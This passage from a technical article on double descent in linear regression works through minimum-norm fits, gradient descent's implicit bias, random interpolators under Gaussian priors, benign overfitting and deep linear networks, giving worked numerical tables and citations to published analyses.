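The first term is the error from directions in which the training examples don't vary, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second is the error from fitting the omitted features as if they were signal, and it grows as n approaches p.

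The expected error is 1.87 with 50 examples and 9.9 with 90, so adding 40 correctly labelled examples makes the predictions about five times worse. The error is 10.9 with 110 examples and falls to 1.81 with 200. The learner needs 1,001 examples to do as well as always predicting zero, because it has access to only a tenth of what determines y.

Nakkiran analysed a more favourable case, in which the learner sees all 1,000 features and the labels carry a little noise (variance 0.01). The squared coefficients again sum to 1. For n examples, the error of the minimum-norm fit, excluding noise in the test labels, is approximately (1 − n/1000) + 0.01 × n/(1000 − n). This gives 0.51 at 500 examples, 0.19 at 900 and 1.0 at 990. Adding examples lowers the error until about 900, because each one reveals another direction of the true coefficients, and then raises it as n approaches the threshold. The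 bias (the first term) falls throughout while the variance (the second) rises, so the number of examples controls a bias-variance trade-off.

The amount of noise affects where test error starts to rise. In Nakkiran's case, it starts to rise at about 900 examples because the noise is weak. In the weak-features example with 100 visible features, the omitted features carry nine times as much variance as the visible ones, and error rises from the start.

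These formulas give the average error. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error around that average, so one can compare confidence intervals at two sample sizes and confirm that the larger sample gives a higher error.

### One fit for every rule

When n equals p, the data matrix is square and, with features like these, invertible, so Xβ = y has exactly one solution, as in the polynomial example. Gradient descent reaches this solution if it runs to convergence, and so does any direct method of solving the equations. Guess and check approaches it as the tolerance shrinks to zero, under any prior that does not rule it out. A rule that picks the solution with the smallest coefficients also gives this one, because there is no other.

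In linear regression, test error peaks because the model must fit the labels exactly when they contain something it cannot represent and the data leave only one way to fit them. Gradient descent does not cause the peak, because every rule that minimises training error gives the same test error as it rises to the peak. Below the threshold, an exact fit normally doesn't exist, but the least-squares solution is unique there too.

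One might suspect that Gaussian features make the peak look worse than it is. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that better features offer little escape. If the labels have noise of variance σ² or more, the minimum-norm fit pays an expected penalty of at least

σ² n/(p + 1 − n)

for any p from n upwards. The proof needs only mild conditions, mainly that the data matrix almost always has full rank. Polynomials and random Fourier features satisfy them, as do the outputs of deep networks with random, untrained weights and smooth activation functions. At p = n = 100, the penalty is at least 100 times the noise variance.

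Stopping slightly short of an exact fit doesn't help much either. This matters for guess and check because of its tolerance. Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, calculated the smallest expected penalty that any algorithm can achieve at p = n if its training error is at most a fraction τ of the noise variance. For large Gaussian problems it is

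σ² (1/(4τ) + τ/4 − 1/2)

The penalty is about twice the noise variance when τ is 0.1 and about 24.5 times the noise variance when τ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as τ goes to zero. A rule avoids the penalty entirely only when its training error is as large as the noise, meaning it has not fitted the noise at all.

The uniqueness argument is exact for linear models with numerical labels and weaker elsewhere. It need not hold for classifiers such as the support vector machines that showed no peak in early work. A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so the fit is not guaranteed to be unique at the size where fitting first becomes possible. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously understood in linear regression, random-feature models and the related kernel methods, but describes a complete theory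 as still out of reach. The case for a shared peak in neural networks therefore rests partly on analogy. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) found a peak in image networks under SGD, but no pronounced peak for an average over approximate posterior samples. This doesn't count against the linear argument, because such an average need not fit the training labels.

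### The least that any interpolating rule must pay

Just past the threshold, infinitely many models fit the training data exactly, so a good choice among them might avoid the peak. Muthukumar and colleagues worked out how well the best possible rule for choosing could do, by considering one that can use the true coefficients β* but must still fit every training label.

Any exact fit β satisfies Xβ = y, and y = Xβ* + e, so X(β − β*) = e. The difference between the fit and the truth has to reproduce the residual on the training examples. If the features are independent with variance 1, test error depends only on the length of that difference, so the ideal rule picks the shortest difference that will do. Its squared length is

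Σ (uᵣ·e)²/sᵣ²

This lower bound applies to every interpolating rule, whether it uses gradient descent, random draws or perfect knowledge of the answer, and the small singular values appear in it again. The same result holds for correlated features once they are rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance.

In the weak-features example with 100 training examples and 110 visible features, any exact fit has an expected test error of at least 10.78, including the error from the test case's unseen features. The minimum-norm fit has an expected error of 10.79, so using the true coefficients to choose among exact fits would reduce the error by only about 0.01. Near the threshold, then, choosing a different exact fit can barely improve on the smallest one. Other exact fits could still have larger errors, since 10.78 is only a lower bound.

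Muthukumar and colleagues also give a simplified bound that depends only on n and p, but it is too loose to show the peak because at the threshold it is only about a ninth of the noise variance. Holzmüller's bound is much sharper there. He stated it for the minimum-norm fit, but Ghosh and Belkin point out that his analysis covers every interpolating rule. Under his bound, the error at 110 features is at least about 9.0, without assuming Gaussian features.

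Mitra compared two interpolating rules. One picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and the other picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions where most coefficients are zero. With noisy labels, test error under both rules peaks where the number of coefficients equals the number of examples. In larger models, their errors differ. When few of the true coefficients were non-zero and the noise was small, the second rule predicted well over a wide range of model sizes where the first predicted badly.

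The floor drops quickly as the model grows, which leaves room for such differences. In the weak-features example it goes from 10.78 at 110 features to 1.61 at 200 and 0.63 at 500. With all 1,000 features visible, no residual is left, so the true coefficients fit the data exactly and the floor is zero. An interpolating rule of that size could in principle predict perfectly, but it has only 100 examples to identify the right fit, and they leave 900 directions unconstrained.

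## How gradient descent chooses among many fits, and why error falls again

Every exact fit has zero training loss, so the loss cannot determine which one gradient descent reaches. In a linear model, that depends on the starting point and the directions of the training inputs.

### Why gradient descent ends at the smallest fit

For linear regression, take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors. A step of gradient descent then changes the coefficients from β to

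β + ηXᵀ(y − Xβ)

The vector y − Xβ lists the current errors, one for each training example. Multiplying it by Xᵀ adds up the rows of X, which are the training inputs, with each row weighted by the error on that example. Every gradient descent step is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. If β starts at zero, then after any number of steps it is still in the *span* of the inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

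The span contains only one exact fit, and that fit is the smallest. To see why, let β̂ be an exact fit in the span and β′ any other exact fit. Both make the same predictions on the training examples, so their difference d = β′ − β̂ satisfies Xd = 0. This means that d is at right angles to every training input, and so to β̂, which is a sum of training inputs. By Pythagoras,

‖β′‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖d‖²

so β′ is longer than β̂. Nor can β′ lie in the span, because d would then be in the span and at right angles to all of it, which only the zero vector can be. Gradient descent converges to an exact fit when its steps are small enough, so it must converge to β̂. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove this for any step size up to one divided by the square of the largest singular value. *Understanding the Double Descent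 Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives a version in which training may start anywhere in the span.

Suppose a model has a single training example, with features (1, 2) and label 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit it, with squared lengths of 25, 6.25 and 5. If training starts from zero, every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2).

The proof also applies to SGD, because the gradient on a batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch. It does not apply to Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. In this example, Adam would move both coefficients by equal amounts and end at (5/3, 5/3), which fits the label but is slightly longer than the gradient descent solution. Two gradient-based optimisers can therefore reach different fits even in linear regression.

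Gradient descent can converge slowly near the threshold. Along a direction with singular value sᵣ, each step multiplies the remaining error in the coefficient by 1 − ηsᵣ². With 100 examples and the largest step size the proof allows, reducing the slowest error a hundredfold takes about 40 steps with 400 features and about 8,000 with 110.

In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) studied training that stops after a fixed number of steps on labels without noise. Their upper bound on test error depends on the smallest non-zero singular value, so it peaks where the number of features is close to the number of examples. Test error also peaked there in their simulation, which had 20 examples and up to 100 features. Exact fits to the same labels would have shown no peak. Stopping early can therefore cause a peak separate from the one that noisy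 labels cause in every exact fit.

### Why extra features shrink the fit

Adding a feature while keeping the same labels cannot lengthen the smallest exact fit, because the old fit still works if the new feature gets a coefficient of zero. The smallest fit usually gets shorter because, as Hastie and colleagues explain, more features can contribute to fitting the labels. If there is one training example, with a label of 1 and p features that all equal 1, the smallest fit gives each feature a coefficient of 1/p, and its squared length is p × 1/p² = 1/p.

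The same argument applies to the noise. The minimum-norm fit is a linear function of the labels, so it equals the minimum-norm fit to Xβ* plus the minimum-norm fit to the residual e alone. The squared length of the latter is

Σ (uᵣ·e)²/sᵣ²

which is the sum that explodes at the threshold. Because it is itself a smallest squared length, adding features cannot increase it for a given e. If the features are independent with variance 1, this sum is also exactly what the fitted noise adds to test error.

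For Gaussian features and noise of variance σ², the expected sum is σ²n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, that is about 11σ² at 110 features, σ² at 200 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. With more features, the model still reproduces every wrong label, but doing so changes its coefficients much less.

### The second descent in the worked example

In the weak-features example with n = 100, write q = p/1000 for the share of the signal in the visible features. Beyond the threshold, the formula of Belkin and colleagues for the expected test error is then

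q(1 − n/p) + (1 − q)(1 + n/(p − n − 1))

The first term is the visible signal that the fit does not recover. The rest consists of the test case's unseen signal, 1 − q, and the fitted noise.

| Features seen (p) | Visible signal not recovered | Unseen signal in the test case | Fitted noise | Expected test error | Expected squared length of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 9.89 | 10.8 | 9.99 |
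| 200 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The two signal columns add up to 0.90 in every row because each new feature moves 1/1000 of the signal from the unseen column to the unrecovered column. The whole second descent in this example therefore comes from the fitted noise. A larger model recovers no more of the signal than a smaller one, but it adds less error when it fits what it cannot explain.

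Of the four sizes in the table, only the largest has a lower error than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1.0. The two errors are equal at 551 features. Even with every feature visible, the fit recovers only a tenth of the signal, and its coefficients have a tenth of the squared length of the true ones.

At that size the minimum-norm rule is far from the best conceivable rule. Its error exceeds the lowest error an exact fit can have by the amount of signal it fails to recover, which grows from about 0.01 at 110 features to 0.90 at 1,000.

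Adding noise to the labels makes the largest model less useful. According to Belkin and colleagues, using all D features is best only if the signal variance is at least D/(D − n − 1) times the noise variance, or about 1.11 times in this example. If the ratio is lower, the learner does best by using no features and predicting zero.

### When the second descent reverses

Hastie and colleagues calculated the error in the limit where p and n both go to infinity while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. Suppose the learner sees every relevant feature, the features are independent with variance 1, the true coefficients have squared length r², and the labels carry noise of variance σ². Leaving out the noise in the test label, the minimum-norm fit has an error beyond the threshold of

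r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The bias on the left rises with γ and the variance on the right falls. If r² is no larger than σ², the error falls all the way but never gets below r², the error from always predicting zero. If r² is larger than σ², the error falls to a minimum at

γ = √SNR / (√SNR − 1)

where SNR is the ratio r²/σ², and then rises again towards r². Take r² = 4 and σ² = 1. The error is about 10.4 with 1.1 times as many features as examples, 3.0 with twice as many and 3.7 with ten times as many. Growth past twice the number of examples makes predictions worse, although the norm of the fit keeps falling.

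Rearranging the formulas shows that the signal the fit recovers is n times the average squared coefficient of the visible features. In the weak-features example, a new feature is as useful on average as the old ones, so the average stays at 1/1000 and the recovered signal stays at 0.10. In the case just described, the same total signal is spread over more and more features, so the average falls and the recovered signal falls with it. The reversal happens because, once the noise term is small, this loss of signal outweighs any further reduction in that term.

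Hastie and colleagues also analysed cases in between, where later features capture less and less of the remaining signal. If the signal is strong enough, the error can be lowest beyond the threshold, but it still rises when the model becomes large enough.

They did find a linear model in which error keeps falling. The labels depend on a few hidden variables (20 in their simulations), and each visible feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. More features help because the measurement noise averages out, so the fit approaches one that uses the hidden variables directly. The features in the linear demonstration in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* are even more informative, since each is the label plus independent noise. Both models have features that share information, unlike the independent ones in the worked example. This is probably closer to how pixels or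 words relate to what a model has to predict.

### Wide networks with a frozen first layer

In the linear models above, adding a feature also adds a dimension to the inputs. Mei and Montanari (2019) separated the two in *The generalization error of random features regression*. They fixed the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random values and fitted only the output weights. The number of hidden units N can then grow while the input dimension d and the number of examples n stay fixed. They derived exact formulas for the test error in the limit where N, d and n are all large.

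Test error peaks at N = n, then falls steadily to its lowest value at infinite width, whereas with independent features it rose again. The peak appears even when the labels are a noiseless linear function of the inputs, because a finite number of random hidden units cannot represent that function exactly and the fit amplifies the residual. In this model both bias and variance peak at the threshold, while in plain linear regression only the variance does.

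Mei and Montanari attribute the good performance of very wide networks to "self-induced regularisation". Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to its input. Part of the output varies linearly with the input, and the rest behaves roughly like independent noise in each example. With many units, this noise-like part has nearly the same effect as an explicit penalty on large weights. Mei and Montanari also found that any additional penalty makes predictions worse above a critical signal-to-noise ratio.

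Strictly, their theorem includes a small penalty that they reduce to zero only after the model is infinitely large. They conjecture that the exact minimum-norm fit has the same error but do not prove it, though their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

### Which features let a model absorb noise

A similar effect explains benign overfitting in linear models. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a minimum-norm fit to noisy labels predicts almost as well as the true coefficients would. This depends on how the features' variance is distributed over directions. A favourable distribution has a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and a great many low-variance ones.

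Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, and only the strong ones affect the label. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10. The weak parts of two examples are almost at right angles, with an inner product of about 0.1. To fit an error of size e in one label, the model can add e/10 times that example's weak part to its coefficients. This changes the prediction for any other example by only about e/100. A hundred such changes with random signs add up to about a tenth of a typical label error, so their variance is about 1% of the noise variance.

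The weak features act like a mild penalty on the strong features, so their fitted coefficients are about 90% of the true values. Some noise also gets into the strong features' coefficients, as it would in an ordinary regression with 10 features and 100 examples, and this adds roughly another 10% of the noise variance to the error.

The general result uses two counts of the directions left after removing the k with the largest variance. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances, the counts are

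rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁  and  Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ²

with all sums over i > k. When the remaining variances are equal, both simply give the number of remaining directions, and inequality lowers them. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, the error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/n + n/R)

where R is Rₖ at k = k*. For the example, this gives 0.10σ² + 0.01σ², in line with the rough calculation. If k* exceeds a fixed fraction of n, the noise costs at least a fixed fraction of σ², however much data there is. Recovering the signal imposes another requirement, that r₀ is small compared with n. In the example r₀ is 20.

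These requirements are in tension because there must be many weak directions, but they can't have too much variance in total. The table shows how the requirements apply to several distributions.

| Variances | Does the error approach the best possible as n grows? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All equal, p = n | No | The noise has no spare directions |
| All equal, p much larger than n | No | The noise does little harm, but the fit also loses most of the signal |
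| λₖ = 1/k² | No | Variances fall so fast that the strong directions number about as many as the examples |
| λₖ = e⁻ᵏ | No | Too little variance is left beyond any k |
| λₖ = 1/(k ln²(k + 1)) | Yes | Variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum |
| λₖ = e⁻ᵏ + ε, for p directions | Yes, if p is much larger than n and pε much smaller than n, but not exponentially small | Many equal weak directions share the noise |

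When the number of directions is infinite and their variances are fixed, benign overfitting occurs only for a narrow range of decay rates. Bartlett and colleagues think it more typically arises as in the last row, where the number of directions is very large but finite.

The result assumes that the residual averages zero at every input, so that it behaves like noise. The omitted features in the worked example meet this condition because they are independent of the visible ones, but the residual from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship does not. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the linear model is wrong in this way, the minimum-norm fit generally fails to approach the best linear predictor, however large the training set. This seriously limits the theory, because real relationships are rarely exactly linear in the features.

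Partial protection from noisy labels may be more common than complete protection. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes a Gaussian process trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with some labels altered. A Gaussian process is a model whose exact fits are minimum-norm fits in a very large space of features. It fitted every label, and its predictions got steadily worse as the number of altered labels rose, but they did not collapse.

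### When small norm is the wrong preference

A small norm helps only if the true function has a small norm in the chosen features. Suppose that only one of the 1,000 features in the worked example matters, so that y = x₁, and that the learner has all 1,000 features and 100 examples without noise. Although this rule is simple, the expected error is 0.90. With independent features of equal variance, the error depends on the length of the true coefficient vector but not on its direction. On average, the minimum-norm fit gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.1 and uses the 999 irrelevant features to fit the rest of the labels. A fitting method that favours few non-zero coefficients, such as the alternative that Mitra studied, suits this problem much better.

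If we record x₁ in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger and its true coefficient becomes 0.1. The hypothesis class still contains the same functions, and the data carry the same information. But under the same Gaussian assumptions, the expected error drops from 0.90 to about 0.01, for the same reason that scaling mattered with the Legendre polynomials. Scaling x₁ down would raise the error.

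The starting point also affects which fit gradient descent reaches. Gradient descent changes only the part of β that lies in the span of the training inputs, so the rest of the starting β remains in the final fit. It therefore ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began. In the example with features (1, 2) and label 5, starting from (4, −2) leads to (5, 0), whose squared length is five times the minimum. More training doesn't reduce this length, since the model already fits perfectly.

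The same geometry applies to some very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training. The network's output is then approximately linear in the change in weights, and gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the data. Hastie and colleagues limit the comparison to this case. When a network learns its own features, training also changes the space in which the norm is measured, and they describe the bias of gradient-based training in fully nonlinear models as a broadly open problem.

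## What a randomly drawn fit does in the same linear model

In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, we can exactly describe both the random interpolator and the fit that gradient descent reaches. If gradient descent starts from zero, their expected errors differ by a single term, whose size depends on the prior.

### The smallest fit plus a random part

Suppose the prior gives each of the p coefficients an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, and we keep only the draws that fit all n training examples exactly.

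Any vector of coefficients splits into a part in the span of the training inputs and a part at right angles to it. Only the part in the span affects predictions on the training examples, so in an exact fit that part must equal the minimum-norm fit β̂. The data place no constraint on the other part. Nor does knowing one part tell us anything about the other, because a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction has independent components along perpendicular directions. Conditioning on the data therefore fixes n directions and leaves the other p − n exactly as they were under the prior. A random interpolator is

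β = β̂ + z

where z has variance t in each of the p − n free directions and no component in the span.

In the earlier example with features (1, 2) and label 5, a random interpolator's weights are the minimum-norm weights (1, 2) plus a random multiple of (2, −1). They might be (3, 1) or (0, 2.5). Both fit the label, but for a new case with features (1, 0) they predict 3 and 0, while the minimum-norm fit predicts 1.

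If the features are independent with variance 1, the random part adds its expected squared length to the test error. It averages zero whatever the labels are, so it neither cancels nor amplifies the existing error. The expected error of the random interpolator is therefore

(expected error of the minimum-norm fit) + t(p − n)

In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) derive the same term for very large problems and write it as σ²(1 − n/p), where σ² = tp is the expected squared length of a draw from the prior.

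### The two error curves

For the weak-features example with 100 training examples, a natural prior variance is t = 1/1000, the average squared size of the true coefficients. The table's errors for random interpolators come from adding t(p − n) to the formula of Belkin and colleagues, and are not published results.

| Features seen (p) | Free directions | Error of gradient descent from zero | Added by the random part | Error of the random interpolator |
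|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.01 | 10.8 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.71 | 0.10 | 1.81 |
| 400 | 300 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Both rules have the same peak, because near the threshold there are hardly any free directions to fill at random. Both errors then fall as the fitted noise shrinks. The random interpolator's error reaches its minimum of 1.40 at about 400 features. Beyond that, each new feature adds 1/1000 to the random part of the error and removes less than that from the fitted-noise part, so the error rises. The random interpolator does worse at every size than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.0.

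With all 1,000 features visible, the random interpolator's error is exactly twice that of the minimum-norm fit, β̂. The true coefficients also fit the data exactly at that size. They differ from β̂ by a vector in the free directions with an expected squared length of 0.90, and so does the random draw. The data don't constrain either vector, so the two are unrelated and their expected squared lengths add up to 1.80, which is the random draw's error. The minimum-norm fit has no component in the free directions, so its error is only the 0.90 from the true coefficients.

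A draw with a small random part is very unlikely. In 900 free directions, the squared length of the random part averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04. The minimum-norm fit has the highest prior density of all exact fits, but almost no draws land near it because vastly more settings lie far from it than close to it.

The random fit fails to beat predicting zero because there are too few examples. If the learner uses all 1,000 features and the labels have no noise, the random interpolator's error with n examples is 2(1 − n/1000), which is 1.0 at 500 examples and 0.2 at 900. A random fit can therefore generalise well in this model, but the minimum-norm fit has half the error when fitted to the same data.

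### The scale of the prior

We could also shrink t as the model grows, as is usual in neural networks. The usual priors and initialisations there make each weight's variance inversely proportional to the width of its layer, and Alexander and colleagues use this scaling in their analysis. The linear equivalent is t = c/p, which keeps the expected squared length of a prior draw at c. The random part then adds c(1 − n/p), which never exceeds c, to the error.

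| Features seen (p) | t = 1/1000 | t = 1/p | t = 0.1/p | Gradient descent from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 200 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 400 | 1.40 | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With t = 1/p, the random interpolator's error keeps falling up to 1,000 features, so the rise in the t = 1/1000 column is not a general property of random picks. The curve slopes downwards because the wider prior increases the smaller models' error, while the error at 1,000 features is still 1.80. With t = 0.1/p, the curve stays close to gradient descent's and ends just below 1.0. If t shrinks faster than 1/p, the random part disappears as the model grows.

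With 1,000 features, a randomly drawn fit predicts better than setting every coefficient to zero only if t is below 1/9000, about a ninth of the average squared true coefficient. A prior that matches the true coefficients is therefore too wide for a single draw to predict well.

A narrow prior also makes guess and check slower. The chance that a draw fits the labels to within a tiny tolerance is proportional to

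t^(−n/2) exp(−‖β̂‖²/2t)

which is largest at t = ‖β̂‖²/n. With 1,000 features, ‖β̂‖² is about 0.10, so the best value for finding a fit is 1/1000. At t = 1/10,000, the random interpolator's error drops from 1.80 to 0.99, but a draw is about 10¹⁴⁵ times less likely to fit. We can still calculate with the conditional distribution, although nobody could reach it by guessing.

The units of the features also matter. When y = x₁, recording x₁ in smaller units cut the minimum-norm error from 0.90 to about 0.01. The same change reduces the error of a random interpolator with t = 1/1000 only from 1.80 to about 0.92, because the other 999 features still receive random coefficients of the old size. A random interpolator gets the full benefit only if the prior is rescaled too. The smaller units shorten the true coefficient vector, and shrinking t to match reduces the error to about 0.02.

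### Averaging many draws

The random part is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the average of all random interpolators is the minimum-norm fit. Averaging m independent draws for the same training data reduces the random part's contribution to the error from t(p − n) to t(p − n)/m. At 1,000 features with t = 1/1000, the error is 1.80 for one draw, 0.99 for an average of ten, and 0.91 for an average of a hundred.

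Zavatone-Veth and colleagues split the error of a single draw into the error of the posterior average plus the spread of the posterior around it. Their results are for single draws. If a researcher averages the predictions of many networks sampled from the posterior and matches gradient descent, that doesn't show that one random interpolator would match it. In this linear model, the average matches gradient descent exactly even when single draws have twice the error. Allowing for noise in the posterior also changes the average.

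### Gradient descent from a random start

Gradient descent can also produce random interpolators, because training does not change the part of the starting point that is orthogonal to the inputs. If the starting point is drawn from the Gaussian prior, that part has variance t in each free direction, as z does. The endpoint of training therefore has the same distribution as the result of guess and check.

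*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls this way of sampling "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to a 2017 paper by Matthews and colleagues. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces a version for noisy labels back to at least Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. In that version, the optimiser fits random noise while a penalty pulls the coefficients towards a random draw from the prior. The solution has the same distribution as the difference between a posterior draw and the posterior average, so adding the average gives a posterior sample. SGD can do the optimisation, which makes the method practical on datasets too large for guess and check.

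The random interpolator column in the table of errors also describes gradient descent started from random coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 1,000 features and the same optimiser and loss, starting there gives an expected error of 1.80, while starting at zero gives 0.90. In this model, the difference between gradient descent and random sampling comes entirely from the starting point.

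This undermines the common claim in its simplest form. Gradient descent from zero has a second descent that lasts up to 1,000 features, but gradient descent from a random start can have the same late rise as guess and check. A random interpolator whose prior has a very small variance behaves almost like gradient descent from zero. A fair comparison therefore has to include the scales of both the prior and the initial parameters. In this model, gradient descent and random sampling are identical when the prior and the initial parameters have the same Gaussian distribution.

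The equivalence depends on the prior being Gaussian as well as on the model being linear. Suppose that, in the example with features (1, 2) and label 5, the prior instead makes each coefficient uniform between −3 and 3. Gradient descent from (3, −3) ends at (4.6, 0.2), which fits the label but lies outside the prior's range, so guess and check could never draw it. Under this uniform prior, the span part and the rest are not independent, so fixing one changes the possible values of the other. Something similar happens in networks with several layers, even when they compute a linear function.

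### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. With a single output, the matrices multiply out to one vector of coefficients β, so the hypothesis class is the same as in linear regression. The parameters, however, are the individual weights, and each coefficient in β is a sum of products of them. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors, the coefficients are neither Gaussian nor independent.

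*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives exact formulas for the posterior of such a network, conditioned on an exact fit, for any depth and any widths. A random interpolator is still β̂ + z, with z equally likely to point in any free direction, and the average is still the minimum-norm fit. But unlike in linear regression, the length of z depends on the labels, because the layers multiply one another and so give all the coefficients a shared random scale. If the labels require a long β̂, the shared scale was probably large, so z is probably long too. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) similarly describes the network as a mixture of simpler Gaussian models with different scales, weighted by the data.

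Hanin and Zlokapa found that, when the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, the strength of this effect depends on a single quantity:

λ = (depth × number of examples) / width

When λ is close to zero, the random part keeps the length it had under the prior. When λ is large, its squared length approaches ‖β̂‖²(p − n)/n, so the network behaves as if t were ‖β̂‖²/n. If that value of t is four times the prior's, their formula gives the random part a squared length of about 2.2 times its prior value when λ = 1, about 3.6 times when λ = 10, and close to 4 times when λ is very large.

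In the weak-features example, t = ‖β̂‖²/n gives errors of about 11.8 at 110 features, 2.62 at 200, 2.00 at 400 and 1.80 at 1,000. These values are approximate because the calculation combines the limiting length with the average size of β̂. The error now falls as features are added, but it is higher than with a fixed t of 1/1000 at every size except 1,000. Close to the threshold, fitted noise makes β̂ long, so t is large, as it would be if the true coefficients were large.

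Hanin and Zlokapa call the limiting posterior optimal because it maximises the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before fitting. As with guess and check, this favours the t at which an exact fit is most likely. This t doesn't minimise the error of a single draw, which in this model is always lower when the random part is shorter. Depth gives the network a reasonable estimate of the size of the missing coefficients, but no information about their direction.

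### Which peaks remain in deep linear networks

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied double descent in deep linear networks drawn at random from their posterior. They compared networks whose hidden weights are random and frozen, so that only the last layer is drawn from the posterior, with networks in which every layer is. With noisy labels, the error in both cases peaks as the number of examples grows. When no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the error becomes infinite where the number of examples equals the input dimension, as in linear regression. Hanin and Zlokapa prove a divergence at the same point for their limiting posterior.

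The versions differ when the network's width varies. The next table applies the formulas of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues to a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer, fitted to 500 noiseless examples. The squared length of the true coefficients is 1, which is also its expected value under the prior.

| Hidden units | Error with frozen hidden weights | Error with all layers from the posterior |
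|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 510 | 25.5 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 3.08 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

A frozen layer with fewer than 1,000 units passes on only some combinations of the inputs, so part of the signal is missing and acts like label noise. An exact fit first becomes possible at 500 hidden units, one for each example, and the error peaks there.

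The fully sampled network has no such threshold. Even one hidden unit with adjustable weights can represent every linear function of the inputs, so the network can fit 500 examples exactly at any width. A random interpolator can therefore lack a peak over model size, but this is due to the architecture and gives no reason to expect random sampling to avoid a peak where a threshold exists.

The error in the last column is the same at every width only because the prior has the right scale. If the expected squared length under the prior is 4 instead of 1, the same formulas give an error of 2.5 for an infinitely wide network, 1.87 with 1,000 hidden units and 1.08 with 100. If it is 1/4, the error is 0.63 for the infinitely wide network and 0.86 with 100 hidden units. The data set the scale of a narrow network, which moves its error towards 1.00 from either side. A very wide network keeps the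 scale of its prior and behaves like plain linear regression. Width therefore helps a random interpolator when the prior's scale is too small and hurts it when the scale is too large. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find that the best network is always either as wide as possible or as narrow as possible.

They obtained these formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Simulations with 100 inputs agreed well with the predictions. For hidden layers of equal width, the formulas also match the results in Li and Sompolinsky's *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020), which were derived differently. That paper removes one layer at a time from the calculation, starting at the output, and summarises each removed layer's effect in a single number that rescales what remains. It also tries a heuristic extension to networks with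 rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. The extension's predictions agreed with simulations when the networks were not too deep or too narrow, which is some evidence that the linear results carry over.

With a single output, depth can change only the length of z, because z is equally likely to point in any free direction. Depth therefore doesn't make the random interpolator more likely to follow one kind of rule than another. Li and Sompolinsky find that with several outputs, a matrix replaces the single number. Hanin and Zlokapa note that multiplying many random matrices also tends to produce a matrix of low rank, whose outputs depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. In a network with several outputs, depth can therefore make simple solutions more likely without any optimiser, which is how it can help the random interpolator in the matrix factorisation studied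 by Alexander and colleagues.

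## How regularisation and averaging remove the peak

The rules compared so far in the linear model all fit the training labels exactly whenever they can, and this exact fitting causes the peak. A rule that allows some training error can avoid the peak, whether it uses optimisation or random sampling.

### A penalty on large coefficients

Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus a charge for large coefficients:

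‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy, and in terms of singular values the coefficient along vᵣ is

sᵣ(uᵣ·y)/(sᵣ² + λ)

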